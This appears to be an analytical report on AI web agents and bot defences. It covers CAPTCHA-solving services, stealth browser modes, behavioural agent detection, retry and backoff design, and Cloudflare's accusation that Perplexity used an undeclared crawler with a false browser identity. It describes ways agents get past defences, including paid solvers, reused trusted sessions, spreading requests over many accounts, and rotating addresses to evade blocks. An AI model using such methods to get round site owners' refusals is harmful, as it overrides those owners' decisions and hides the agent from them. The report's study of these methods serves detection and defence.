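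The researchers also tested whether permission to bypass defences made agents more successful. In 222 visits, a second version of the prompt allowed agents to use outside solvers and other bypass techniques. The overall success rate did not improve, and the researchers found no sign that agents could adapt their approach to use this permission.

That doesn't show that such permission is harmless. The researchers used this prompt only where the normal one had failed, so they tested it only on the hardest cases. The prompt also kept the limit of 15 seconds or one retry, so an agent that followed it had almost no time to try anything else.

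### Stealth modes that drew attention

Some agent software offers a "stealth" mode meant to make the browser look less automated. In the French tests, stealth modes often got past fewer defences than ordinary ones. BrowserUse's stealth set-ups passed four of the nine defences, while its ordinary cloud set-ups passed six or seven. Crawl4AI's default mode passed five, and its two stealth modes passed four and six.

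Fayolle and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to inconsistency. A stealth mode changes only some of the traits that a browser reports, which can create the mismatches that fingerprinting checks for.

This explanation fits Crawl4AI better than BrowserUse. BrowserUse's browser traits were much the same with stealth on or off, but 98% of the IP addresses it used in stealth mode belonged to data centres, compared with 2% in its ordinary cloud mode. Cloudflare and Google already distrusted those addresses. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was deliberate or a mistake, and stealth mode may have failed because of the addresses alone.

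Agents may not remain this bad at imitating people. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) already tests artificial typing and mouse movements against detectors trained to distinguish them from a person's.

### Solved puzzles for sale

An agent's ability to solve a CAPTCHA matters less if someone else will solve it for a fee. *Broken Gates*, a paper by researchers at Florida International University, compared seven commercial solving services with eight agents on login pages protected by hCaptcha, reCAPTCHA v2, reCAPTCHA v3 or Turnstile.

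A solving service receives the details of a challenge and returns a token, a piece of code showing that the challenge was passed. Some services employ people, some use software, and some use both. They charge between $0.10 and $5 per thousand solutions. The researchers ran 100 trials for each defence that a service supported, and had the defence's own provider verify each token.

All seven services passed reCAPTCHA v2 every time. Only two offered to solve hCaptcha. Both passed its easy version every time, while on the hard version one passed every trial and the other passed 58%. reCAPTCHA v3 shows no puzzle and gives each visit a score from 0 to 1. The services reached the usual passing score of 0.5 in an average of 23% of trials. Three never reached it, and the best did so in 63% of trials.

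The Florida researchers explain that a solved puzzle can be passed from one computer to another, whereas reCAPTCHA v3 scores the session that produced the token. A service can produce a valid token in its own data centre, but the token gets a low score because Google has little reason to trust the browser there.

The evidence that silent checks resist paid solvers comes from reCAPTCHA v3 alone. The researchers also class Turnstile as a silent defence, but all six services that supported it passed it every time. The reCAPTCHA v3 result is still important because that check is common. The researchers examined the front pages of 350,174 popular sites and found one of the four defences on 35,786. Of those, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3 and 3% used hCaptcha. Many sites put these checks on login or sign-up pages instead, so the true totals are higher.

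### Judging the browser instead of the puzzle

The researchers first tested six agents as their makers supply them. The cloud versions of BrowserUse and Skyvern could get through visible puzzles, and both companies describe built-in systems for solving them. Manus got through none of the defences in 20 attempts at each. It often interacted with the CAPTCHA but couldn't complete it. Comet, Perplexity's browser, declined every trial over concerns about bypassing a login. The researchers treated this as a safety policy and left Comet out of their comparison, which is fairer than recording it as blocked.

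Skill at puzzles made no difference on reCAPTCHA v3 because it has no puzzle. The researchers tested four agents that they could run themselves, changing only the browser and account that each agent presented to the site. Each agent went from no successes in 20 attempts to at least 18. A sample of 20 is small, but chance is very unlikely to produce a change that large.

The next experiment used the same trusted browser and account but varied the language model. Between 55% and 99% of runs completed the login, depending on the model and the agent. reCAPTCHA v3 gave every completed login a passing score, and the other runs failed because the agent never finished the form. Better models helped agents finish the form more often but did not affect whether reCAPTCHA passed them.

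Turnstile's verdict depended more on how the agent's software controlled the browser than on the account, which made little difference. The invisible form of the older reCAPTCHA v2 fell somewhere between Turnstile and reCAPTCHA v3. The researchers write at one point that both versions of reCAPTCHA admitted every agent that presented the trusted account, but in their results v2 still rejected two of the four. The results therefore support their explanation well for v3 but only partly for v2.

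A silent check measures whether a session resembles those of trusted visitors. This is useful against crude bots but is a poor guide to what a visitor intends to do. The check may give a low score to an agent looking up one hotel price from a new browser in a data centre, and a high score to a program testing stolen passwords from a trusted browser.

It also changes the cost of abuse, because a solving service charges for every puzzle, while trust in a browser and account can carry over from one attempt to the next. In the Florida tests, reCAPTCHA v3 added no measurable cost once the agent had that trust. Raising the passing score wouldn't help much, since the agents scored as high as real users.

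### Why reCAPTCHA v3 gave different results

BrowserUse passed reCAPTCHA v3 in the French study but, using its standard browser, failed all 20 attempts in the Florida study. All three scripted browsers also passed in the French study, which suggests that reCAPTCHA v3 was unusually lenient there.

The age of the sites may explain part of this. The Florida researchers had kept their pages online for more than eight months, with regular harmless visits, because defences of this kind use past traffic to judge new traffic. The French sites had been collecting traffic for only 20 days when the tests began on 28 January, so Google may have had too little information to judge their visitors well.

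IP addresses could matter too. Agents running on the French researchers' own computers used a university connection, so their results might not hold for an agent in a data centre or a home. The scoring also favours the French agents, because they passed if they succeeded once, while the Florida researchers reported how many of 20 attempts succeeded. For an established site, the Florida result on reCAPTCHA v3 is probably the better guide.

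The two tests also differed on visible CAPTCHAs. BrowserUse's cloud version could solve hCaptcha and reCAPTCHA v2 in the Florida test but not Prosopo in the French test, where it sometimes found the button but failed to click it. A built-in solver may not cover less common CAPTCHAs. If so, Prosopo may have done well partly because fewer sites use it, and that advantage would shrink if more sites adopted it.

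Neither group tested the expensive bot-management products that banks and airlines buy, so neither can say how agents would fare against them. The agents also keep changing. Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools during their four months of data collection, and most of the models they used date from 2025 or earlier. Google has since moved reCAPTCHA into a broader fraud-prevention product, although the Florida researchers say the verification process they tested remains the same.

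### Recognising agents by the way they type

The French researchers also found that an agent could pass a defence and still be easy to recognise. They trained a classifier on each visit's internet address, encrypted connection and browser traits, and with all three it identified the kind of visitor correctly 99.3% of the time. The test sites' defences had let in many of those visitors.

One reason for caution is that the human side of that comparison consisted of 40 visits, made by hand from two of the researchers' own Linux laptops. The classifier learned to distinguish agents' visits from those 40, which is much easier than distinguishing them from visits by everyone who uses the web.

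*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a study from the University of California, Davis, used a broader human sample and compared the behaviour of seven agents with that of 56 students on a test website. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided among booking a flight, shopping and writing in a forum, while the site recorded typing, scrolling and mouse movements.

The students moved the mouse continuously across the page, but the agents jumped the pointer straight to whatever they were about to click. Some agents pasted whole phrases into a form or filled it in without pressing any keys. Those that did type were much faster and more regular than the students. Agents also tended to scroll in sudden jumps.

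Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a visitor was human and, if not, which agent it was. They measured it by F1 score, which combines the share of each group it finds with how often its identifications are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.999 using behaviour alone but 0.82 using browser traits alone, partly because three agents could look identical when they ran on the same computer.

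That near-perfect score applies to tasks the classifier had already seen. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the behavioural score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traits raised it to at least 0.93. A real site has many kinds of page, so the lower figures are probably closer to what its owner could expect from behaviour alone.

A site that waited for the best result from behavioural detection might also get it too late to stop the agent. Detection kept improving for about three minutes, and most agents finished their tasks within that time. When the classifier also used browser traits, it needed only about a minute.

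The researchers also compared their classifier with Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots. The classifier recognised all seven agents, while Cloudflare's tools fully blocked only Manus. The comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on the same seven agents performing the same tasks on the same site. It had no category for agents outside its training data. Cloudflare's tools have to work on millions of sites without blocking too many human visitors.

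Even a small error rate would be a problem because people far outnumber agents. In Packer's count, described earlier, people made up about 56% of visitors and AI agents 0.2%, or about 5,600 people and 20 agents in 10,000 visits. A detector that caught every agent but wrongly flagged 1% of people would flag 56 people and 20 agents. Those 56 might include people who dictate text or use a keyboard instead of a mouse, whom the study's undergraduates may not represent well.

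Wang and colleagues expect the behavioural differences to shrink. The agents they tested did not actively try to hide, and their makers could give them more human-like movements. The makers could do this for an innocent reason, such as making websites work more smoothly, but it would still make honest and dishonest agents harder to tell apart.

### What honesty costs an agent

In the Davis test, Cloudflare's tools fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed their tasks. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, and Wang and colleagues think it was blocked because it declared its identity. In France, Scrapy similarly lost access because it obeyed a file that the other downloaders never opened.

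ChatGPT Agent, which adds a signature to its requests so that sites can verify who operates it, was one of only two agent set-ups that Turnstile stopped. Fayolle and colleagues suspect that something in its request headers slowed the verification, but they don't say that the signature was responsible.

If declared agents lose access and undeclared ones keep it, developers have less reason to declare theirs. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) warns that sites may also block researchers' automated browsers or show them different content, which can distort studies of the web. Of the 81 papers it reviewed from leading venues, 83% did not discuss this problem.

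An agent in the user's own browser gets past defences more easily because it benefits from the trust the user has built up with sites. But if it behaves badly, sites could penalise the user's account.

The Florida researchers advise sites to treat a solved challenge as weak evidence that a visitor is human. They recommend that sites check on their own servers that each token belongs to the request it came with, so that nobody can use it twice, and tie trust to a particular device, so that it is harder to transfer. These measures would make abuse harder, but a site still could not tell whether a legitimate customer had sent the agent. To address this, the researchers suggest studying a credential that a user could give to one identified agent. A site could then admit an agent buying a train ticket and still keep other bots out, which Fayolle and colleagues expect some site owners to want.

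## Rate limits and how often an agent should retry

Sometimes the right response to a refusal is to wait and try again. If the agent looking for a hotel room price receives status code 429 instead of the page, the hotel's server has counted too many requests and will probably serve the page later. The agent has to decide how long to wait and how many times to try before it stops.

### What the status codes mean

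*Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) introduced status code 429 for rate limits. The server may add a Retry-After header, a line of data sent with the response, which gives either the number of seconds to wait or the date and time to retry. In the paper's example, a site allows each logged-in user 50 requests an hour, and the header gives a wait of 3,600 seconds.

The page sent with that header mentions the hourly limit, but its only guidance on how long to wait is "Try again soon". An agent that works from a screenshot or a list of the page's elements would have to guess what "soon" means, unless the software around the model passes the header on.

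Each site decides how to count requests and identify users. As Nottingham and Fielding explain, it might count requests for one page, for a whole server or across several servers, and it might identify a user by a login or a cookie. An agent can't tell from outside how much of its allowance is left or whether refused requests count against it.

Status code 503 means that the server can't handle the request for now, because of overload or maintenance. Like 429, it can come with a Retry-After header. Both codes suggest that the problem is temporary, whereas a 403 does not. The HTTP standard advises clients not to repeat a forbidden request automatically with the same credentials. The server may explain the refusal but doesn't have to. MDN's *403 Forbidden* gives an example in which a request to delete a user fails and the response states that only an administrator may do that. An agent that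 receives such a message knows that trying again is pointless.

The word "automatically" was added later to the advice on 403. In a message to the group that maintained the standard, Reschke (2013) relayed a proposal to insert it, on the grounds that people sometimes change something elsewhere and then resubmit the request. For example, if the hotel's site refuses the agent because the user hasn't accepted its terms, the user can accept them and ask the agent to try again.

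An agent may also get no status code. Answering every excess request with a 429 uses up resources, so Nottingham and Fielding allow a server under heavy load to drop connections instead. The agent's software can easily misclassify a dropped connection as a network fault and retry at once, which adds requests when the server is least able to handle them.

### Waiting longer each time

If the hotel's response includes a Retry-After header, the agent should wait at least that long. Without one, the usual method is exponential backoff, which doubles the wait after each failure until it reaches a cap:

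wait before retry n = the smaller of the cap and base × 2^(n−1)

With a base of 1 second and a cap of 60 seconds, the first six waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds, or 63 seconds in total. A 10-second cap shortens the last two waits to 10 seconds each and the total to 35 seconds.

Waits are capped because doubling soon makes them very long. The twelfth would last 34 minutes. But AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, which draws on the experience of Amazon's cloud-computing business, explains that clients that have reached the cap keep retrying at a constant rate. Amazon's engineers therefore usually limit the number of retries as well.

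Backoff works best for short disruptions. All six retries would fail in just over a minute against the one-hour limit in Nottingham and Fielding's example. Even with no cap on retries, an agent would make eleven useless ones in the first 34 minutes, and the twelfth would come after 68 minutes. A single retry after one hour would get the price eight minutes sooner.

Doubling the wait after each failure doesn't stop a group of agents from retrying at the same time. Suppose a price-comparison company runs 20 agents in parallel and the hotel's site refuses all of them at the same moment. They will all retry after 1 second, again 2 seconds later and again 4 seconds after that. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) warns of such clusters. It also warns that if clients retry immediately, a "retry storm" can follow, in which new and repeated requests compete until the service fails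 completely.

The remedy is jitter, a random change to each wait. One common version, full jitter, picks a random time between zero and the wait the formula gives. If the 20 agents would all have waited 16 seconds, full jitter spreads their requests over those 16 seconds, so the server gets a little more than one a second instead of 20 at once. It also halves the wait on average, so six retries typically take about 32 seconds.

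Agents that start at different times can still become synchronised. *Jitter* (Brooker, 2015) cites simulations by Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson in which systems that began out of sync became synchronised by communicating over a network. Adding randomness broke the loop that caused this. Brooker, an engineer at AWS, recommends randomness more generally when a system lacks the information to do the right thing, because it at least stops the system from making the same mistake every time. An agent that can't see a site's other visitors lacks that information.

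A Google Cloud outage in June 2025 shows the damage synchronised retries can do, although it didn't involve web agents. According to Vercel, a web-hosting company, tasks in one of Google's internal services restarted without randomised backoff and overwhelmed a shared database table. Recovery took about 2 hours and 40 minutes in the worst-affected region, because engineers had to slow down the creation of new tasks there, and about 40 minutes elsewhere. Vercel's account is second-hand, and the regions may have differed in other ways.

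When a server sends a Retry-After header, an agent should wait the full stated time and then add a random delay, or jitter. If it instead picked a random time between zero and the stated wait, it would almost always return too early. Adding the delay after the wait matters most when the header gives a clock time instead of a number of seconds, because even agents that the site refused at different moments would otherwise return at the same time.

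### How retries multiply

Each layer of an agent's software may have its own retry rule. When the agent opens the hotel's page, the model calls a browsing tool, which uses an HTTP client to send the requests. Suppose the client makes up to 4 attempts before it reports a failure, the tool calls the client up to 3 times, and the model calls the tool up to 5 times. The hotel's server could then receive 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 requests for one price. If all 20 of the comparison company's agents do this, the server could receive 1,200.

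Nobody intends the agent to send 60 requests, but each of the model's five calls to the tool leads to twelve attempts, and the tool reports only five failures to the model. Backoff in the HTTP client doesn't help much. If only the client waits, with pauses of 1, 2 and 4 seconds, its schedule starts again from 1 second every time the tool calls it. The pauses over 15 rounds add up to 105 seconds, plus the time the model takes between calls. One agent could therefore send more requests in a few minutes than the site in Nottingham and Fielding's example allows in an hour.

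AWS gives a similar example from inside a large service. A customer's request passes through five layers, and each layer tries three times. If the database at the bottom begins to fail, its load rises 243-fold (3⁵), and it may never recover. Amazon usually retries at a single layer.

For an agent, it is less obvious which layer that should be. The HTTP client can read the status code and the Retry-After header, which suits it to handling waits of a few seconds. But it has no information about whether the user needs the price today or would accept another seller. A sensible division is for the client to retry a few times and then pass the status code and the stated wait to the model, with retries switched off in the tool between them. The model can then tell the user that the site's stated wait is an hour, and shouldn't call the tool again just because the request failed.

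Developers can add extra layers of retries without noticing, because some software retries by default. Brooker notes in a 2023 update to *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* that most AWS software development kits include backoff and jitter in their standard and adaptive modes. A developer who wraps such a kit in another retry loop multiplies the attempts. Developers can also make the opposite mistake of relying on backoff that a library doesn't have, so AWS tells them to test for it and never assume it.

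Good defaults also depend on the type of error. Sample code from AWS retries up to a set number of times after a 429 or a gateway timeout (one server waited too long for another) and stops after any error it doesn't list. An agent built this way would stop at a 403 unless its developer had decided otherwise.

Limiting an agent's steps is a poor substitute for limiting its requests. In the hotel example, a five-step limit like the one in *SCOPE* would permit all 60 requests, because attempts by the tool and the HTTP client don't count as steps.

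A shared retry budget deals with this more directly. Amazon uses a token bucket, which AWS says it added to its software development kit in 2016. Each retry uses a token, and once the tokens run out, clients can retry only at a fixed, slower rate. Suppose the comparison company gave its 20 agents a shared budget of 30 tokens for the hotel's site, plus one new token a minute. In the first two minutes, the agents could make about 32 retries between them, however many layers each agent had. Without the budget, they could make 1,180.

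Another option is a circuit breaker, which stops all requests to a service once errors pass a threshold. AWS is wary of circuit breakers because they are hard to test and can make recovery much slower. Slow recovery is a good reason for caution inside Amazon, where it hurts Amazon's own customers, but it matters less when an agent is visiting someone else's website. If the comparison company's agents stay away from the hotel's site for ten minutes too long, the company has an out-of-date price and the hotel's server receives fewer requests.

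An agent can safely repeat a price lookup, because reading a page doesn't change anything, but repeating a booking could reserve a second room. If the connection fails after the agent presses "Book", the hotel may already have accepted the booking. The HTTP standard therefore advises against automatically retrying such requests unless the client knows that repeating them has no further effect or that the first one never took effect. Some services let a client attach a token so that the server carries out a repeated request only once. An agent using an ordinary hotel website probably can't count on that, so it should look for a confirmation or ask the user before trying again.

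### When to stop

Each failed retry is some evidence that the block is permanent. The following calculation illustrates this with invented probabilities.

Suppose the agent thinks a block is equally likely to be temporary or permanent. Suppose also that each retry has a 50% chance of getting past a temporary block and no chance of getting past a permanent one. Out of 16 such blocks, 8 would be temporary. The first retry would get past 4 of them, the second 2 more and the third 1 more. That leaves 9 blocks after three failed retries, and only 1 of them is temporary. A fourth retry would get past that one half the time, so its chance of success is 1 in 18.

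| Failed retries so far | Probability that the block is temporary | Probability that the next retry succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 1/18 |
| 4 | 1/17 | 1/34 |

More generally, if p is the initial probability that the block is temporary and s is the chance that a retry gets through a temporary block, the probability that it is temporary after k failures is

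p(1−s)^k ÷ [p(1−s)^k + 1 − p]

The agent should retry only while the chance of success multiplied by the value of finding the price exceeds the cost of another request. If finding the price is worth ten times the cost of a retry, the first two retries are worthwhile, the third breaks even and the fourth isn't worth making. Three retries would have been enough in 7 of the 16 cases. Unlimited retries would add at most one more success, and in the other 8 cases the agent would never finish.

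The result depends heavily on the starting probability, which the status code can help estimate. If a 429 puts the probability that the block is temporary at 90%, that probability is still 53% after three failed retries, and a fourth retry has a 26% chance of success. If a 403 puts it at only 10%, even the first retry has just a 5% chance of success, which is too low to justify the same effort.

The calculation also treats each retry as an independent test, which is wrong when retries come close together. If the hotel's limit lasts an hour, an agent that fails six times in the first 63 seconds learns almost nothing after the first failure. If it applied the formula mechanically, it would send six requests that had no chance of success and then wrongly conclude that the limit was permanent.

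It is also unclear whose burden the agent should consider. AWS calls retries "selfish" because a client uses more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. Another request uses very few of the operator's resources, so a rule that considered only those would allow far too many retries. The hotel bears the rest of the burden and has no say in the rule. This is a good reason for developers to set a fixed maximum instead of letting the model decide on each retry.

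The calculation helps an agent guess how long an obstacle will last, but it shouldn't determine whether the agent retries after a deliberate refusal. If a hotel has decided not to allow agents on its website, a later attempt may get through because one of the hotel's servers hasn't yet received the new rule. The agent still doesn't have permission, however likely the attempt is to succeed. It should stop and report the refusal, and try again only if the hotel changes its decision or the user resolves whatever caused the refusal.

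Some sites send a 403 for a temporary limit. AWS also points out that this kind of error can go away on its own once a change has reached every part of a system. An agent that always stops at a 403 will therefore sometimes give up on a page that would have opened ten minutes later. This is a modest loss, and the user can still ask again.

A rate limit can also amount to a deliberate refusal. If the hotel allows each visitor 50 requests an hour, a company that needs 1,000 could spread them over 20 accounts or addresses and never receive a 429. This is circumvention, because the agents together exceed the limit even though each one stays within it. Waiting for the next hour respects the limit, as does asking the hotel for a larger allowance.

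In the tests described earlier, some agents kept reloading a blocked page, while others gave up quickly. Because the barriers in Liu and colleagues' test never lifted, a model that did well on it might still give up on a 429 error that would have cleared in two minutes.

### What automated requests cost a website

The best-documented costs come from crawlers. Petrillo and Müller report in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that bandwidth use at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, has risen by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. Bots account for 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic.

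The difference comes from caching. Wikimedia keeps copies of pages in five caching centres, which can often answer a reader's request without contacting the two main data centres. Crawlers go through everything, including pages that few people read, so their requests more often go to a main data centre. Taken at face value, the two percentages mean that a bot's page view causes more than three times as much traffic to the main data centres as a person's. The true ratio is probably lower, because bots also use access points that don't count as page views.

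The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reprinted an account in which the foundation attributes much of the growth to programs that collect openly licensed images from Wikimedia Commons for AI models. The steady extra load leaves less room for sudden surges of readers, such as the one on 8 May 2025, when the Vatican announced the election of Pope Leo XIV. Petrillo and Müller explain that during these surges readers crowd onto an article while editors keep changing it, so the cached copies keep going out of date and the main servers have to do more of the work. The foundation's staff also spend a significant part of their time dealing with bots.

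None of these figures measures agents. An agent that opens one popular article for a user puts about the same load on Wikipedia as a human reader. In Packer's count, such agents made up 0.2% of visitors, so their total load is probably small on most sites.

A single request from an agent may still require more work from the server than average. Most agent requests HUMAN Security counted went to product and search pages. A search for a double room next Friday usually needs a fresh check of availability, which a stored page can't provide.

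Retries could also give agents a larger share of a site's requests than of its visits. At Packer's rate, 10,000 visits include about 20 agents. If a fault made each of them send 60 requests instead of one, they would send 1,200 requests to a site that was already failing. That is equal to 12% of all the visits if everyone else opened a single page.

For now, crawlers' behaviour probably affects agents more than agents contribute to it. Petrillo and Müller report that some crawlers ignore robots.txt, get around rate limits or give a false identity. Wikimedia finds it hard to tell automated visitors apart because any of them can claim to be a well-known bot. Its countermeasures can also affect users who caused no trouble. An agent that has requested only one page may therefore receive a 429 because of a crawler.

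## Perplexity's undeclared crawler and Cloudflare's blocks

On 4 August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, a company whose AI search engine answers questions from web pages, of hiding its identity to access websites that had blocked it. Perplexity rejected the accusation the same day. The accusation concerned the software and network connections that Perplexity runs behind its model, whereas in most of the tests described earlier, a language model chose what to do at a barrier.

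### Cloudflare's test

Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still reach their pages after they had disallowed it in their robots.txt files and set their firewalls to block both names its programs use, PerplexityBot (its search crawler) and Perplexity-User (its fetcher for users' questions). Corral, Singhal and colleagues write in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that they first confirmed that the blocks on these names worked.

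The Cloudflare team then bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and the public could not discover. Each site's robots.txt file prohibited all automated access, and firewall rules blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When the team asked Perplexity about these domains, it still gave detailed answers about their contents.

Judging by the logs, Perplexity appears to have got around the block with an undeclared crawler. After the firewall blocked the declared crawler, another visitor requested the pages while identifying itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. It used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range and switched between addresses and networks.

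Corral and colleagues used machine learning and network signals to recognise the same crawler elsewhere on Cloudflare's network. They report finding it on tens of thousands of domains, where it made 3–6 million requests a day. Perplexity's declared agent, Perplexity-User, made 20–25 million a day. If both figures are right, between 11% and 23% of the combined requests were undeclared.

ChatGPT behaved differently in the same test. Its fetcher read robots.txt, found that crawling was disallowed and stopped. Cloudflare then removed the rule from robots.txt but showed the fetcher a block page, and it stopped again. No other crawler tried to fetch the site afterward in either case.

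Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. It also added the undeclared crawler to a blocking rule that all its customers can use, including free users.

### Perplexity's reply

According to Harrison's *Debating The Open Internet* (2025), Perplexity first responded that the bot "isn't even ours". Perplexity then published a longer defence, *Agents or Bots?* (2025), disputing Cloudflare's data and its use of the word "crawler".

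Perplexity says that Cloudflare mistook other companies' traffic for Perplexity's. It attributes the 3–6 million daily requests to Browserbase, a company that rents out cloud browsers. Perplexity says it used Browserbase only for specialised tasks and made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through it. It also says that Cloudflare obscured its methods and declined to answer questions about them, and that the published diagram of Perplexity's crawling looks nothing like the real system.

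Perplexity argues that fetching a page to answer a user's question is not crawling, because it happens only when a person has asked for something specific. If someone asks for the latest reviews of a new restaurant, Perplexity opens the relevant pages, reads them and writes a summary. It says that it doesn't store these pages or train on them, and points out that Google's user-triggered fetchers also put the user's request ahead of robots.txt.

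Perplexity also argues that if an automated tool is suspect even when it serves a person, then email clients and web browsers are suspect too. It warns that Cloudflare's view would lead to a "two-tiered internet", in which companies like Cloudflare decide which tools work and a person researching a medical condition could lose access to information because of the assistant they had chosen.

### What the logs can show

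Cloudflare's evidence is much better for the test domains than for the millions of requests elsewhere.

Almost nobody else had a reason to visit the test domains, so a visit soon after a question to Perplexity very probably resulted from that question. The answers also contained details from the pages. When Cloudflare blocked the undeclared visitor too, Perplexity used other websites and its answers became less specific, which suggests that this visitor had been supplying the details. Perplexity's reply doesn't mention the test domains, but its own figure of 45,000 requests a day could easily include those from a few test questions.

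Outside the test domains, Cloudflare could not match each request to a question, so it relied on recognising visitors by their technical traits. This method could lead to the error Perplexity describes. Browsers rented from one company may look much alike whoever is using them, and Browserbase's *Billions of agents, one internet* says that hundreds of businesses use its service. A fingerprint taken from Perplexity's visits to the test domains might therefore match many of Browserbase's other customers.

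Both companies could be partly right. Perplexity may have sent undeclared browsers to sites that had blocked it, and Cloudflare may have greatly overestimated how often it did so. If Perplexity's number is correct, it made at most 1.5% of the 3–6 million requests. Neither company's post includes the data an outsider would need to settle this.

The logs also can't show why the undeclared browser visited. Cloudflare reports no comparison site that let Perplexity in, so the browser may sometimes visit sites that haven't blocked anyone. Perplexity's software might also switch to a full browser whenever a simple fetch fails, for instance because a page needs scripts to load, and so treat a refusal as a technical fault. That would be careless engineering rather than deliberate deception, though the site owner would see the same result.

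A better test would give each visitor slightly different content. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that did this. One visitor might read that the fictional Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. The researchers asked 18 chatbots about the sites and checked which details they repeated. If a chatbot consistently repeats details that only one visitor received, that visitor is probably supplying the chatbot with content, whatever name the visitor uses. Cloudflare could have identified the source of Perplexity's answers this way without relying on timing.

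Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the result because it sells bot management, and it said in its post that customers who used this product to block bots were already protected. Fast Company Middle East's *Inside the looming AI-agents war* notes that the accusation came a month after Cloudflare announced it would block AI crawlers by default. Perplexity had an interest too, because its answers get worse when websites block it. These interests are a good reason to want independent confirmation, but they don't explain how Perplexity could describe pages on unlisted domains.

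Harrison, an investor, concludes that Perplexity did what Cloudflare accused it of. That seems right for the test domains. But he goes too far in reading Perplexity's reply as an admission that the bot was its own, since Perplexity admits only to occasional use of Browserbase.

### Whether a user's agent is a crawler

Perplexity has a reasonable argument that robots.txt doesn't cover pages fetched at a user's request. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard addresses crawlers, meaning automated clients, and doesn't mention fetches of this kind. The paper also gives the counterargument that a browser shows the page to a person, whereas an AI search service passes it to software, which makes the service more like a crawler.

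The firewall rules are harder for Perplexity to explain away. Cloudflare's customers had specifically blocked Perplexity-User, the program Perplexity uses to answer people's questions. These sites had refused it whether or not it counts as a crawler, and a user's request to read a page doesn't oblige the site to serve it.

Giving a false identity is worse than ignoring robots.txt. A site owner can still use a firewall rule to block a fetcher that ignores the file but uses its own name. If the fetcher then changes its name and IP address, the owner can no longer block it without the risk of blocking human visitors too.

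Some users see nothing wrong with this. Harrison quotes one who thinks it appropriate for a program that retrieves a page for a user to identify itself as a browser. A publisher he quotes replies that agents don't see adverts, sign up for newsletters or otherwise support the site. Perplexity gains a customer by giving the user a convenient answer, but the publisher pays to serve the page and may lose a reader.

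A service also differs from a browser if it uses a page fetched for one customer to answer another. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did this. OpenAI kept pages for about 30 minutes, and the other two often kept them for a day or more. This spares the site some requests, but the owner can't tell how many people received an answer based on one visit. The researchers report no such test for Perplexity, so its claim that it doesn't store pages may be true.

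The law on ignoring robots.txt is unsettled. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a paper on contract law, says that doing so is "not clearly illegal", while *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites legal research arguing that violations may have legal consequences. Amazon has since brought claims against Perplexity over a different kind of program, an agent that runs in the user's own browser. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that this agent uses the same links and buttons as the user.

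### How far crawlers and fetchers obey robots.txt

Academic measurements show that Perplexity is not alone in disregarding site owners' wishes, but also that several large companies' crawlers do follow robots.txt.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, tested crawlers on websites they controlled. OpenAI's GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and crawlers from Amazon, Apple and Meta obeyed robots.txt. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, did not. PerplexityBot never visited, so the researchers couldn't test whether it complied.

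In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt file on a busy university website and watched how visitors responded. One version allowed most bots into only one folder, and a stricter one closed the whole site to them. Each stayed in place for two weeks. The table gives the share of each program's requests that the file allowed, counting requests for robots.txt itself as allowed.

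| Program | Purpose | One folder open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerplexityBot | Search | 90.0% | 20.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | Users' questions | 13.1% | 100% |
| GPTBot | Training | 30.5% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Training | 100% | 100% |

When robots.txt disallowed the whole site, about four in five requests under PerplexityBot's name still went to disallowed pages. This doesn't prove that Perplexity sent them, because anyone can use the name, and Kim and colleagues found that impostors could explain some apparent violations. The table would also leave out any visits Perplexity made while identifying itself as a browser.

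ChatGPT-User and GPTBot obeyed the stricter robots.txt file completely but mostly ignored the milder one, which opened only one folder. A fixed policy of obeying or ignoring robots.txt wouldn't produce that pattern. OpenAI may have changed something between the two periods, or its software may have misread the milder file.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that bots comply less as the rules become stricter. Average compliance was 61.8% with a request to wait 30 seconds between pages, but only 26.1% when the whole site was closed. These percentages aren't really comparable, because bots could comply with the 30-second wait by accident in a way they couldn't with a closed site. A bot that requested one page and left counted as respecting the wait, and many bots were already that slow before the rule existed.

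Requests from the fetchers that answer users' questions grew more than 15-fold during 2025, according to a Cloudflare count cited by Chen and colleagues. Fastly, a network company, attributed about a fifth of AI bot traffic in mid-2025 to these fetchers.

Between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues tested these fetchers on two websites of their own. They tagged each address they gave to a service so they could match requests to questions without relying on the name each visitor gave. Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt before nearly all its page requests and cached the file for about an hour. OpenAI's fetcher never requested it. Cloudflare had praised the same OpenAI fetcher in 2025 for reading robots.txt and stopping, so its behaviour seems to have changed. That fits OpenAI's position that the file may not apply to such visits.

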